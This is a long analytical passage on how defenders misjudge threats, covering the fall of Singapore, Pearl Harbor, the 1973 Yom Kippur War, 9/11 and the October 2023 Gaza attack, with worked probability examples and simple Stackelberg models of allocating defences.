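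The Royal Air Force and the army disagreed about airfields. For years the government had left the east coast undeveloped so that an invader would find few roads. In the 1930s the air force wanted bases there because its aircraft had short range and bad weather sometimes kept them from crossing the central mountains. The army replied that it lacked the troops to guard such bases and that the enemy might capture them. It asked for a guarantee that enough modern aircraft would be there when war came. By December 1941 the air force had three airfields in Kelantan and another at Kuantan, but few aircraft, and Percival had to spread two brigades along the coast to protect them. In a popular history, Lippman blames the air force for choosing sites in the north without consulting the army. Percival's version implies that the two services discussed the question without settling it. Air Chief Marshal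 Robert Brooke-Popham, the commander-in-chief in the Far East, defended a forward deployment in a despatch also published in The Gazette. He argued that Britain would have had to hold most of Malaya in any case, to deny airfields to the Japanese.

The largest obstacle was the war in Europe and the Middle East. Air Vice-Marshal Paul Maltby cited its "prior and acute claims" in his report on the air operations, which was also published in The London Gazette. In August 1940 the Chiefs of Staff decided to defend the whole of Malaya, mainly with aircraft, and set a target of 336 by the end of 1941. In October local commanders said they needed 566. The Chiefs of Staff accepted their estimate of the troops required but refused to raise the aircraft target.

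| Part of the defence | What officers thought necessary | What Malaya had |
|---|---|---|
| Food reserves | 180 days | About 180 days, December 1941 |
| Infantry | 26 battalions plus 566 aircraft, or about 40 battalions without strong air support | Two Indian divisions in the north, each a brigade short, with other brigades further south, May 1941 |
| Tanks | Two regiments | None, 1941 |
| Aircraft | 336 to 566 | One Hurricane squadron and a few Buffaloes, after seven weeks of fighting |
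| Line across southern Johore | A connected system covering the base | Unfinished |
| 15-inch shells for land targets | 250 | One, January 1942 |

Britain had corrected its threat model on paper by 1940, but parts of the defence adapted at very different speeds. Food and infantry came closest to meeting the revised need, because Malaya could buy food from its neighbours, and India and Australia could supply much of the infantry. Tanks and modern aircraft had to come from factories that were also supplying the war against Germany. Percival could revise the forecast in a single document, but each change to the defence needed a separate decision by people with other demands to meet.

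The corrected forecast produced one bold plan, Operation Matador. FEPOW Family's *The Defence Plan* describes how an Indian division would advance into Thailand and occupy Singora before the Japanese could land there. The operation needed a head start of at least 24 hours, and until 5 December 1941 the commander-in-chief could not order it without permission from London. British troops were still on their own side of the frontier when the Japanese came ashore. Preparing for Matador had also taken time away from the defences at Jitra, where the same division would have to fight if the plan did not go ahead.

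Lack of money was not the only reason the guns were short of ammunition for land targets. On 24 May 1941 the commander in Malaya asked London to approve a change to the ranging instruments so that the 15-inch guns could fire further. It would cost £12 per instrument, and the War Office agreed in six days. Percival dates the request for more ammunition against land targets to the period when the Japanese were already advancing south, more than three years after Dobbie's warning. Shells of that size are expensive and take months to ship, so London might have refused an earlier request, but it could not have delivered them in three weeks.

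Before the war, Brigadier Ivan Simson, Percival's chief engineer, recommended that the army build new fixed defences. According to Phan (2024), in *The Other Men Who Surrendered Singapore*, Percival and his headquarters rejected the idea because they thought such work was bad for morale. On 23 December 1941 Percival ordered officers to look for defensive positions on the north shore, and in early January he ordered urgent construction. By then air raids were driving civilian labourers away, and he had promised most of the remaining labourers to the air force for airfield repairs.

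Keeping the coastal guns in action also tied down troops, because Percival had to hold the outlying places where some of them stood. He put an infantry battalion on Tekong Island, off Changi, and left the garrison at Pengerang on the far side of the strait. He also kept men on the south coast because a landing from the sea remained possible.

### The landing at Sarimbun

On 31 January 1942 the last British troops withdrew to the island. Percival estimated that the Japanese could attack it with three divisions, about 60,000 men. He had some 85,000, of whom perhaps 70,000 were armed and equipped, many of them hardly trained. They had to guard 72 miles of coastline. He considered holding the coast thinly and keeping a large reserve, but decided to stop the Japanese on the beaches. He thought that the island was too small for a long battle inland and that a successful landing would damage morale.

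In his despatch, in FEPOW Family's *Appreciation of the Situation*, Percival states that he expected the attack "to develop from the west", where the strait was narrow and the main road down the peninsula ended. He also thought a second force would probably come down the Johore River towards Changi, in the north-east. The main landing came in the north-west, around Sarimbun Beach. The despatch contradicts the usual account that he expected the main landing in the north-east.

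Percival's deployments are hard to reconcile with a firm belief that the Japanese would land in the west. The 22nd Australian Brigade, about 3,000 men in three battalions, held 16,000 yards (nine miles) of the north-western shore, or about 330 men per mile. If Percival had spread all his armed men evenly round the coast, each mile would have had about 970, although many of them were gunners and supply troops who could not have held a beach.

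General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander, encouraged doubt about where he would land. According to FEPOW Family's *Chronology of Singapore*, he planned to land his 5th and 18th Divisions in the north-west while the Imperial Guards made a diversion in the east to suggest that Changi was the target. His men carried landing craft overland from the west coast of Johore and hid them in rivers opposite the Australians.

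The first boats crossed at about 8.45 p.m. on 8 February. In FEPOW Family's *Attack on Singapore*, Percival says he later learned from Japanese sources that 13,000 men landed during the night and another 10,000 soon after dawn. Some accounts put the attackers at only about 10,000, which would still be three times the size of the brigade. Shelling had cut the telephone lines, so the artillery responded late to calls for help. The defenders also made little use of their beach searchlights. Around midnight the Australian battalions tried to fall back, and many men became separated from their units.

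Percival released his central reserve at 8.30 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after the first landing, once he had decided that an attack in the north was unlikely. The reserve arrived at about midday. It consisted of two weak battalions totalling 750 men, so even a prompt release would have provided very few troops.

If Percival really expected the attack from the west, he had forecast correctly for a second time and again defended the threatened area too weakly. If he expected it in the north-east, he was wrong, and his despatch makes his judgment at the time look better than it was. He waited for an attack on the northern sector, which fits the second reading somewhat better, but it would also fit a commander who expected two landings and did not dare to commit to one.

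### Whether a better layout could have saved the island

Many historians think the layout of the defences hardly matters. In 1992 Phan asked four of them whether the British could have held on and reversed the course of the campaign, and all four answered that Japan would have won eventually. The Singaporean historian Ong Chit Chung thought that even a general like Rommel or Montgomery would have struggled to hold the island without air and sea power, though he might have delayed the defeat. In a despatch reported in NZPA's *Failure in Malaya*, Wavell said the Japanese moved so fast that the British never had time to make up for their initial weakness.

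This is probably right as a judgement on the island in February 1942. More pillboxes at Sarimbun and a few hundred high-explosive shells would have killed more Japanese soldiers, but Yamashita could have brought reinforcements, and Percival could expect few. By 15 February the island had less than a day's supply of water.

The argument is weaker when it treats the shortage of aircraft as separate from the planning. From 1940 the British plan for Malaya relied on air power because there would be no fleet. The Chiefs of Staff left the aircraft target at 336 and then missed it, which left Malaya without its main defence against the threat they now expected. Twice as many modern fighters might have inflicted much heavier losses on Yamashita's landings in the north, whereas extra coastal guns would have done nothing to stop him. Singapore therefore had too little of the right equipment as well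 as a stock of the wrong kind. The government may have been right to accept the shortage, since it had to put Britain's survival first.

*Out-Generalled, Outwitted and Outfought*, an article in an Australian army journal, gives more weight to the commanders and calls the Japanese victory in large measure "a triumph of command". Yamashita took over only in November 1941, inherited someone else's plan and carried it out in seventy days. A better British commander might have slowed him. That would have had some value, because Percival believed the Japanese wanted to finish quickly and send their troops and aircraft elsewhere. But delay could not have saved Singapore unless Britain had used the time to send the ships and aircraft it had already decided it could not spare.

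## How warnings are read to fit the expected attack

Defenders who suffer a surprise attack have usually had some evidence that it was coming. In March 1940 the French command received a report of German bridging equipment opposite Luxembourg, but it still sent its reserve towards the Netherlands. Such evidence often fails to change a plan because people interpret it using a preconception, a belief they already hold about the attacker. Analysts need preconceptions, since they can make nothing of a report about tanks on a road without some idea of what the tanks are for. But a wrong preconception is dangerous when almost any new report can be read to fit it.

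### How a wrong belief survives

An army's belief that its neighbour will not attack this year affects what intelligence it collects. Its agents, listening devices and reconnaissance flights are limited, and using a secret source may expose it. Commanders therefore save these for dangers they take seriously, and learn little about the others.

The belief also affects which reports count as signals. An intelligence service receives far more reports than its senior officers can read, so someone has to choose which to pass on. That person looks for the signs they would expect before an attack and files any report that matches none of them.

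Even a report that reaches senior decision-makers has to be interpreted. Troops near a border are as consistent with an exercise as with an invasion, and an analyst who thinks war is unlikely will prefer to explain them as an exercise. If the troops then go home, he was right, and he will be more confident in that explanation next time.

Finally, commanders choose an alert to suit the attack they expect, and some precautions against one kind of attack make another kind easier.

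Each of these choices can be sensible. An analyst who changed his whole view of the enemy after every odd report would be useless. But the choices also support one another, because an army that has a harmless explanation sees no reason to look for information that would contradict it.

### Pearl Harbor: saboteurs and shallow water

On the morning of 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. American planners had thought of such an attack. Time's *U.S. At War* quotes a letter from early that year that ranked the dangers to the fleet in harbour: bombing from the air first, then torpedo planes, then sabotage, with submarines, mines and gunfire lower down. The writer considered the defences satisfactory against everything except the two kinds of air attack. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who led the fleet, and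 Lieutenant General Walter Short, who led the army forces that protected its base, both received copies.

In February 1941 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, told Short that the real perils were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine. In 1944 Marshall testified that, as far as he could recall, "we did not" anticipate an attack on Hawaii. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's report, prints the two statements side by side. Both may be honest, since an officer can list a danger in a letter and no longer expect it ten months later.

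By December Short was most worried about sabotage. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* explains that 37% of Hawaii's population was of Japanese origin, and that Short wanted to avoid stirring people up by showing anxiety. He had three levels of alert and ordered the one against sabotage. His men parked their aircraft wing to wing, because a few guards can watch a tight row more easily than planes scattered round an airfield. Planes should be spread out to protect them from bombers, since one bomb can wreck several that stand together. Most of the army's fighters also needed four hours' notice to fly. No saboteurs appeared, and the planes were parked in rows when the Japanese pilots attacked.

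Short had told Washington that his alert was against sabotage, and nobody there told him it was the wrong one. The Defense Department's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (Dorn, 1995) concluded that responsibility for the disaster should be "broadly shared" and not fall on the two commanders alone.

The navy's mistake about torpedoes began with an assumed minimum depth of water. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft dives before it levels out, so it may hit the bottom in shallow water. In November 1940 British carrier aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships in the harbour of Taranto. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, wrote that month that his concern for the fleet at Pearl Harbor, "already great, has become even greater". But in February 1941 he told Kimmel that a successful drop needed at least 75 feet of water, so the shallow water at Pearl Harbor limited the need for anti-torpedo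 nets. In the same letter, now the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), he also objected that the nets were expensive and very heavy, took a long time to lay, and used up about 200 yards of space in a crowded harbour.

*Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of the congressional inquiry, records that Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district in Hawaii, replied that the harbour was 45 feet deep and advised against nets partly for that reason. Kimmel agreed that there should be no nets until a lighter one was developed. In June the Navy Department withdrew the 75-foot rule. Its new letter, *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), warned that recent torpedoes had made much shallower dives and that no anchored ship could count on depth for safety. It added that an attack in ten fathoms or more was "much more likely".

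| | Depth of water in feet |
|---|---|
| Minimum for a torpedo drop, February 1941 letter | 75, with 150 desirable |
| Taranto, according to the February letter | 84 to 90 |
| Taranto, according to the June letter | 78 to 90, perhaps 66 to 72 for several torpedoes |
| Where an attack was "much more likely", June letter | 60 or more |
| Pearl Harbor | 45 |

The depths given for Taranto in the February letter were consistent with the 75-foot rule. The figures in the June letter suggested that the British might already have broken it. But an officer in Hawaii who read that attacks were much more likely in 60 feet of water, and knew that the water in his harbour was 45 feet deep, could reasonably take the correction as further reassurance. The Japanese had meanwhile added wooden fins to their torpedoes to keep them from diving too deep.

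The wrong figure was one obstacle to nets, but Kimmel might have refused the heavy ones even if he had known about the fins, because his ships needed room to move and to leave quickly. Still, an admiral who expects torpedoes and has no nets will look for other protection, such as longer air patrols, which he won't do if he thinks the water is too shallow for torpedoes.

### Signals and noise

*Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, is the most influential account of why the warnings failed. Wohlstetter asks why the country was unprepared even though American intelligence could read Japan's top-secret codes and predict most of its diplomatic moves. Her answer borrows the distinction between signals and noise from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the surrounding mass of irrelevant or conflicting evidence that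 points elsewhere.

History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other intelligence in 1941 suggested Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier alarms had come to nothing and made the Americans less alert. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The same report can be a signal for one question and noise for another. Evidence that Japan would attack the Philippines, for example, was correct but drew attention away from Hawaii.

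Collecting more information may not help, because an intelligence service that doubles its intake also doubles the noise. Analysts need some idea of what to look for, and Wohlstetter saw in them a "very human tendency" to notice signals that support what they already expect. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted by Powell's, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine concern with a few dangers that are familiar but not necessarily likely.

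Another explanation is that American officers despised the Japanese. History News Network reports that Kimmel, asked privately after the attack why he had been caught out, used a racial insult and said he had never thought the Japanese could manage such an attack so far from home. Noise can mislead even an unprejudiced analyst, but an officer whose contempt leads him to underestimate the enemy may disbelieve even a clear signal. One remark, omitted from the transcript of the hearings, is not enough to show how far such contempt affected decisions, but contempt would help to explain why a danger that headed the list in early 1941 seemed less pressing by December.

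### The Israeli "concept" of 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked Israel across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel had captured the territory on both fronts in the 1967 war and held it with a small regular army, so its defence depended on having enough warning to call up its reservists.

The Israeli cabinet set up an inquiry in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report the Agranat Commission (1974) put the main blame on an "obdurate adherence" to what officers called the concept. It had two premises:

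- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, above all by attacking its main airfields.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

There were good grounds for both assumptions. In 1967 Israeli aircraft had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a few hours, leaving Egyptian troops in the desert without air cover. A well-placed Egyptian source had told Israel that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range aircraft before he would fight. Syria was much weaker than Egypt and had strong reasons not to face Israel alone.

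Late in 1972 Sadat decided to fight without the aircraft. His generals planned to cross the canal, take a strip of land a few miles deep and stay under the cover of the anti-aircraft missiles on their own bank. They hoped this would be enough to break the diplomatic deadlock. Because the army did not mean to advance beyond its missile cover, it did not need to destroy Israel's airfields. Israel expected Egypt to try to reconquer the whole Sinai peninsula. The belief about air power may still have been true of that kind of war, but it did not apply to the limited attack Egypt was planning.

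Israeli analysts correctly believed that Syria would wait for Egypt before attacking. This made matters worse, because those who were sure that Egypt was not ready could conclude that Syria was not about to attack either, however many tanks it brought up to the Golan Heights.

In the days before the war, the research department of military intelligence received many warning reports. Egyptian and Syrian forces stood along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. The department explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years, which was how Egypt had disguised it. Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had extra ways to gather information that might have settled the question, but he did not use them. The Commission attributed this "exaggerated caution" to his belief in the concept. On 5 October his branch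 still rated the probability of war as "low", and even as "lower than low".

Zeira had also promised the army that he would always be able to warn it in time for an orderly call-up. The army had built its defence plans on this promise, but the Commission found no grounds for one so absolute. The army had no detailed plan for its regular troops to hold off an all-out attack on both fronts without the reserves. At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at about 2 p.m., which left about nine and a half hours for a call-up that normally took a day or more.

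The promise of timely warning did more harm than a wrong forecast alone would have done. An army that expects peace but prepares to be wrong can survive its mistake, just as a reserve that can move by lorry limits the damage from guarding the wrong road. The Israeli army relied on the same officers to judge whether war was likely and to guarantee timely warning if they were wrong.

Israel's leaders had few chances to hear doubts about the concept, because military intelligence was the only body in the country that assessed intelligence. The chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister all received the same estimate. Zeira had headed military intelligence for a year and had inherited its way of thinking. Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, who ran the research department, testified that he had been willing to reconsider the concept from time to time, but the Commission found that his written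 estimates never departed from it. According to Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, one intelligence officer who predicted a Syrian attack just before the war was reprimanded. CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) also described complacency in the ground and air forces before the war, which it contrasted with the navy's excellent performance.

The Commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, Lieutenant-General David Elazar. It thought Elazar should have proposed a partial call-up at the start of the week to keep some balance between the two sides' forces, whatever he believed about Egypt's intentions. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had followed his generals' advice. The news agency JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* reported that many Israelis thought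 this far too lenient.

### An air defence that looked outward

On 11 September 2001 members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners that had taken off from American airports. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada created in 1958 to defend against Soviet bombers, was responsible for defending the airspace. Its mission covered threats from any direction, but its operators watched for aircraft approaching from abroad. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Return of NORAD* counts only seven sites where fighters stood ready, each with two aircraft, around the edge of the United States.

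The 9/11 Commission report's chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* concluded that "America's homeland defenders faced outward." NORAD had practised against hijacked aircraft used as weapons, but its planners assumed that such an aircraft would come from overseas, which would give them time to identify it and send up fighters. For one exercise, someone proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from abroad crashed into the Pentagon, but the planners rejected it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

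Some officials did consider an attack from inside the country. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a tabletop exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules from the president for using them, and there was no procedure for getting those rules. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

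The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered a suicide hijacking in August 1999 and judged it unlikely, calling it an option of last resort. Its analysts assumed that al-Qaeda would take hostages to bargain for the release of prisoners, and a suicide hijacking "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue". Earlier hijackers had often used hostages to bargain, but al-Qaeda had already used suicide bombers in trucks and would use them in a boat the next year.

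Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a method for avoiding surprise. Analysts imagine how an attack might come, list the signs that would precede it, collect information on those signs and prepare a defence or an earlier alarm. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never applied this method to aircraft as weapons. The Commission believed that if the Center had done so, it would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed a suicide attacker able to fly a large jet, which they had never had. Flight training would then have been on the list of signs. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and senior CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Because nobody had decided beforehand what such news would mean, it had no effect on the government's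 warnings.

The old threat model was still in people's minds on the morning of the attack. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the Commission's report, describes how fighters from Langley in Virginia took off to protect Washington and flew east over the ocean. They went the wrong way because the order gave no location for the target, a standard flight plan sent aircraft out to sea, and the lead pilot and a controller thought the plan overrode the order. Nobody had told the pilots about hijacked airliners, so when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he "reverted to the Russian threat" and thought of a cruise missile from the sea.

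NORAD probably could not have stopped the attacks even if it had been watching for threats from inside the country. It received at most nine minutes' warning about any of the four aircraft. Changing its posture earlier would have been expensive, and before September 2001 al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The Commission accepted that such a change would have been "a tough sell", but faulted NORAD for not examining the intelligence and making the case. Defences on the aircraft would have been cheaper, and the Commission named stronger cockpit doors and crews trained for a different kind of hijacking.

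### The Gaza barrier in October 2023

In the 2014 war, Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, sent fighters into Israel through tunnels. Israel responded by building a barrier about 65 kilometres long, which it completed in December 2021. A concrete wall with sensors extended deep underground to block tunnels. A steel fence six metres high stood above it, with cameras, radar and remotely operated machine guns.

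The underground wall seems to have worked, because on 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked above ground. Under cover of a heavy rocket barrage, its fighters used drones to knock out cameras and guns, broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers, and flew over it on paragliders. They and others who followed them killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that officers had believed Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in a large war, and had expected intelligence to warn them if this changed. They thought that, at worst, Hamas could cross the border in about eight places, but it had prepared more than 60. The army had therefore left hundreds of soldiers to face an attack by thousands. A fence only delays determined attackers, so it protects people only if troops arrive before the attackers get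 through.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan, a Hamas document code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. The document described the rockets, the drone attacks on cameras and guns, and the crossings by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched it, a colonel dismissed her conclusion. Israeli intelligence had identified the threat and then ruled it out as infeasible, as the French planners had done with a fast march through the Ardennes.

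The night before the attack, the security services noticed that Hamas members were switching on phones with Israeli SIM cards. Officials have said this had happened before without an attack. Senior officers discussed it and other signs for several hours, found harmless explanations, and did not put the border on full alert.

The inquiries have not settled who was responsible for what. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Major-General Sami Turgeman judged several of them inadequate and criticised the army for not properly investigating its handling of Jericho Wall. It also remains unclear how much of Hamas's earlier restraint was deliberate deception and how much was Israel's own interpretation. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has blamed the security chiefs for failing to warn him. They say they warned him in 2023 that Israel's enemies saw its internal quarrels as an opportunity.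 The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, has also pointed to the government's policy of buying quiet in Gaza. At the end of 2025 the government had still not appointed a state commission like Agranat's, which could have questioned both the government and the security chiefs.

### Why most warnings are false

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, thinks no reform will end such failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms decay once the memory of the disaster fades. He blamed the major failures less on analysts who missed the facts than on leaders who dismissed correct estimates. Betts considered two of the usual remedies, worst-case analysis and devil's advocacy (deliberately arguing against the accepted view), impractical or mixed blessings because they create new problems while solving old ones.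 Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973 and still had one in October 2023.

His argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that an enemy attacks in one week out of 500. A certain sign, such as troops moving up to the border, appears before 90% of attacks and also in 5% of quiet weeks. This looks like an excellent sign. Over 500 weeks, however, it will appear on average 0.9 times before an attack and 24.95 times (5% of 499) in a quiet week. The probability of an attack when the sign appears is

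0.9 / (0.9 + 24.95) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5%.

The sign has made an attack about seventeen times more likely than in an ordinary week, but it will still be a false alarm about 28 times out of 29. A commander who puts his forces on alert every time gains from doing so only if an alert before a real attack prevents damage worth at least 29 times what one alert costs. Moving aircraft apart will often meet that condition, but calling up a large part of a country's workforce may not. False alarms also make people stop believing warnings. Israel called up some of its reserves in the spring of 1973, against Zeira's advice, and no war came, so his opinion carried more weight that autumn.

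A second sign with the same percentages would raise the probability to 39% if it were independent of the first. Real signs are rarely independent, because an exercise, like an invasion, produces troop movements, bridging equipment and radio traffic together.

The table uses the same arithmetic to show the probability of attack that two mistaken analysts would calculate, if the signs are independent. The first underrates the chance of war tenfold but reads each sign correctly. The second has the right figure for the chance of war but explains the signs away by assuming that each turns up in half of all quiet weeks.

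| Analyst | One sign | Two signs | Three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on both | 3.5% | 39% | 92% |
| Thinks attacks come once in 5,000 weeks | 0.4% | 6% | 54% |
| Thinks each sign appears in 50% of quiet weeks | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Two analysts can both be wrong to doubt that war is coming, one because he thinks war is unlikely and the other because he has an innocent explanation for every warning sign. After one sign they still agree, but after three the first has changed his mind and the second has hardly moved. The Israeli research department resembled the second analyst. Egypt had held exercises before, so it was right to treat an exercise as common, but the size of the build-up in October was very unusual.

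This partly answers Betts. He is right that a defender who wants to miss nothing will be overwhelmed by alarms, and CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of his later book, agrees that a "zero defects" standard would hinder reform. But defenders can still judge whether an attack is likely separately from deciding what to do. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies this kind of updating to Pearl Harbor, the decision to warn also depends on how fast the crisis is moving and on the preferences of the person who receives the warning. A 3.5% probability is too low to justify a forecast of war, but it may be high enough to justify a minor precaution, or the partial call-up that the Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have proposed.

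### What hindsight does to the evidence

Everyone who studies these cases knows how they ended. Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage the 9/11 Commission quotes, that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect of hindsight in experiments published in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. When he asked how likely each ending had been beforehand, people tended to give a higher probability to the one he had told them was true.

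Investigators start from the attack and search backwards for warnings that match it, so they find the flight school in Minnesota and the letter that put bombing at the top of the list. No commission gathers the equally persuasive warnings about Siberia or the Panama Canal. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings.

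This objection does not apply to some criticisms, because a careful reader could have made them at the time without knowing what the enemy would do. In June 1941 an officer could have noticed that some of the torpedoes at Taranto might have run in less than 75 feet of water. In the summer of 2001 someone could have asked the Counterterrorist Center for its list of signs that terrorists meant to use aircraft as weapons, and learned that it had none. In September 1973, whether or not Egypt was going to attack, an auditor would have had good reason to ask Zeira what his promise of a timely warning was based on, and to ask the army what it would do if no warning came.

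## Dividing limited defences when the attacker chooses the route

A defender who reads every warning correctly still has to divide his forces before the attack, and the attacker may be watching him do it. Economists and computer scientists study this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender places his defences and the attacker looks at them before picking a route. The game is named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. Gan, Guo and colleagues note in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) that Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling systems built on such games. Even a very small version of the game can be used to calculate how much worse a defender does with a wrong threat model.

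### The best division

Suppose an attacker can reach a town from the north or the south. Without guards, an attack from the north does 100 units of damage and one from the south does 60. The defender has only enough guards to cover one route completely, but he can split them between the two. Half cover, for example guarding a route for half the hours, chosen at random, halves the expected damage from an attack there. The attacker studies the split and takes the route where he expects to do more damage.

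If the defender puts every guard in the north, the attacker goes south and does 60 damage. With an even split, the attacker goes north and does 50, while an attack from the south would do only 30. The defender can improve on the even split by moving guards from south to north until an attack on either route would do the same damage. If the defender moved any more, the attacker would switch to the south. The damage is equal at 62.5% cover in the north and 37.5% in the south, when an attack on either route does 37.5.

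In general, let v_i be the damage that an attack on route i does if nobody defends it, c_i the share of that route the defender covers, from 0 to 1, and m the total cover he has. An attack on route i then does v_i(1 − c_i). The defender wants to make the largest of these figures as small as possible. If L is the smallest loss he can achieve, the best division is

c_i = max(0, 1 − L/v_i),

where the c_i add up to m. Every defended route does the same damage, L, and a route that would do less than L when open gets no guards. Adding up the cover on k defended routes and solving for L gives

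L = (k − m) / (sum of 1/v_i over the defended routes).

For the town this is (2 − 1) / (1/100 + 1/60) = 37.5.

If the defender has only 0.3 units of cover, he should put all of it in the north. An attack there would do damage of 70, and one through the open south would do only 60, so the attacker still chooses the north. Moving any cover south would therefore increase the loss. The defender should start covering the south only when he has more than 0.4 units in total, because 0.4 units in the north reduce the damage there to 60. Leaving a route unguarded is a mistake only when an attack through it would do more damage than an attack on the routes the defender did cover.

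### What a wrong forecast costs

Now suppose the defender again has one full unit of cover but thinks an attack from the south would do only 12 in damage, much as French planners underrated the Ardennes. He applies the right formula to this wrong estimate, puts 0.893 of his cover in the north and 0.107 in the south, and expects to lose 10.7 on either route. The attacker goes south and does 53.6 in damage.

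| Defender's belief | Total cover | North | South | Loss he expects | Loss he suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| South does only 12 | 1 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 10.7 | 53.6 |
| Attack comes from the north with 90% probability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| Correct values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Overrating a route also increases the damage a defender suffers. A defender who thinks an attack through the south would do 100 units of damage splits his guards evenly and loses 50 in the north, which is 12.5 more than necessary. But he expected to lose 50, so the attack will not surprise him.

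The defender in the third row has both damage figures right, but he wrongly assigns a fixed probability to each of the attacker's routes, as an insurer would for floods. At 90% for the north and 10% for the south, a full unit of cover saves 0.9 × 100 = 90 in the north and 0.1 × 60 = 6 in the south, so he sends every guard north and expects to lose 6 in the south. The attacker sees that the southern road is empty, takes it and does 60 in damage. The defender would have made the same choice with any probability for the north above 37.5%, so a more careful estimate would probably not have helped him.

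The 90% figure may have been accurate when he wrote it down, since an attacker facing no guards would prefer the north, but it stopped being accurate when the guards arrived. Unlike a flood, an attacker can change route in response to defences. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, treat this ability to adapt as the basic difference between protecting against attacks and protecting against disasters.

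The equalising division does worse if the attacker cannot see the guards and really does come from the north nine times in ten. The defender who trusted his 90% then loses 6 on average, and the one who equalised loses 37.5. If the attacker cannot use the southern route at all, the first defender loses nothing and the second still loses 37.5. A defender with strong evidence that his enemy is committed to one route might reasonably gamble on it. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) recommends the more cautious assumption that a terrorist group has all the information it needs and will use its resources to do as much damage as possible. This is sensible against an enemy who scouts his targets, as al-Qaeda instructed its members to do, but it can waste money against a less capable one.

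### When the attacker wants something else

So far the attacker has wanted whatever hurts the defender most. Real attackers have their own aims, and the defender may not know them. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses four situations:

- The sites are independent, so guarding one does nothing for the others.
- The defender can also spend on border defence, intelligence or operations against the group, which protect every site when they succeed.
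- Some of the danger has no enemy behind it, as when a country prepares for both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks of disease.
- The defender does not know which targets the terrorists prefer.

Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, explain how Powell finds the best allocation of a fixed budget. Each extra guard at one site reduces the expected loss there but increases it elsewhere, because the terrorists become more likely to strike the other sites. When there are many sites, Powell uses a minimax procedure, which looks for the allocation with the smallest worst-case loss, as the equalising formula does for the town. He assumes that better defences always make a target less attractive, which would be wrong for terrorists who want the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded building.

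*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) summarises a model that Vicki Bier, a risk analyst, developed with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. Each target has one value to the attacker and another to the defender, who knows only how likely each of the attacker's possible values is. The attacker sees the defences perfectly and can strike only once. He multiplies each target's value to him by his chance of success there and attacks the target with the highest result. Each additional dollar spent defending a target reduces the attacker's chance of success by less than the dollar before, and no amount of money reduces it to zero.

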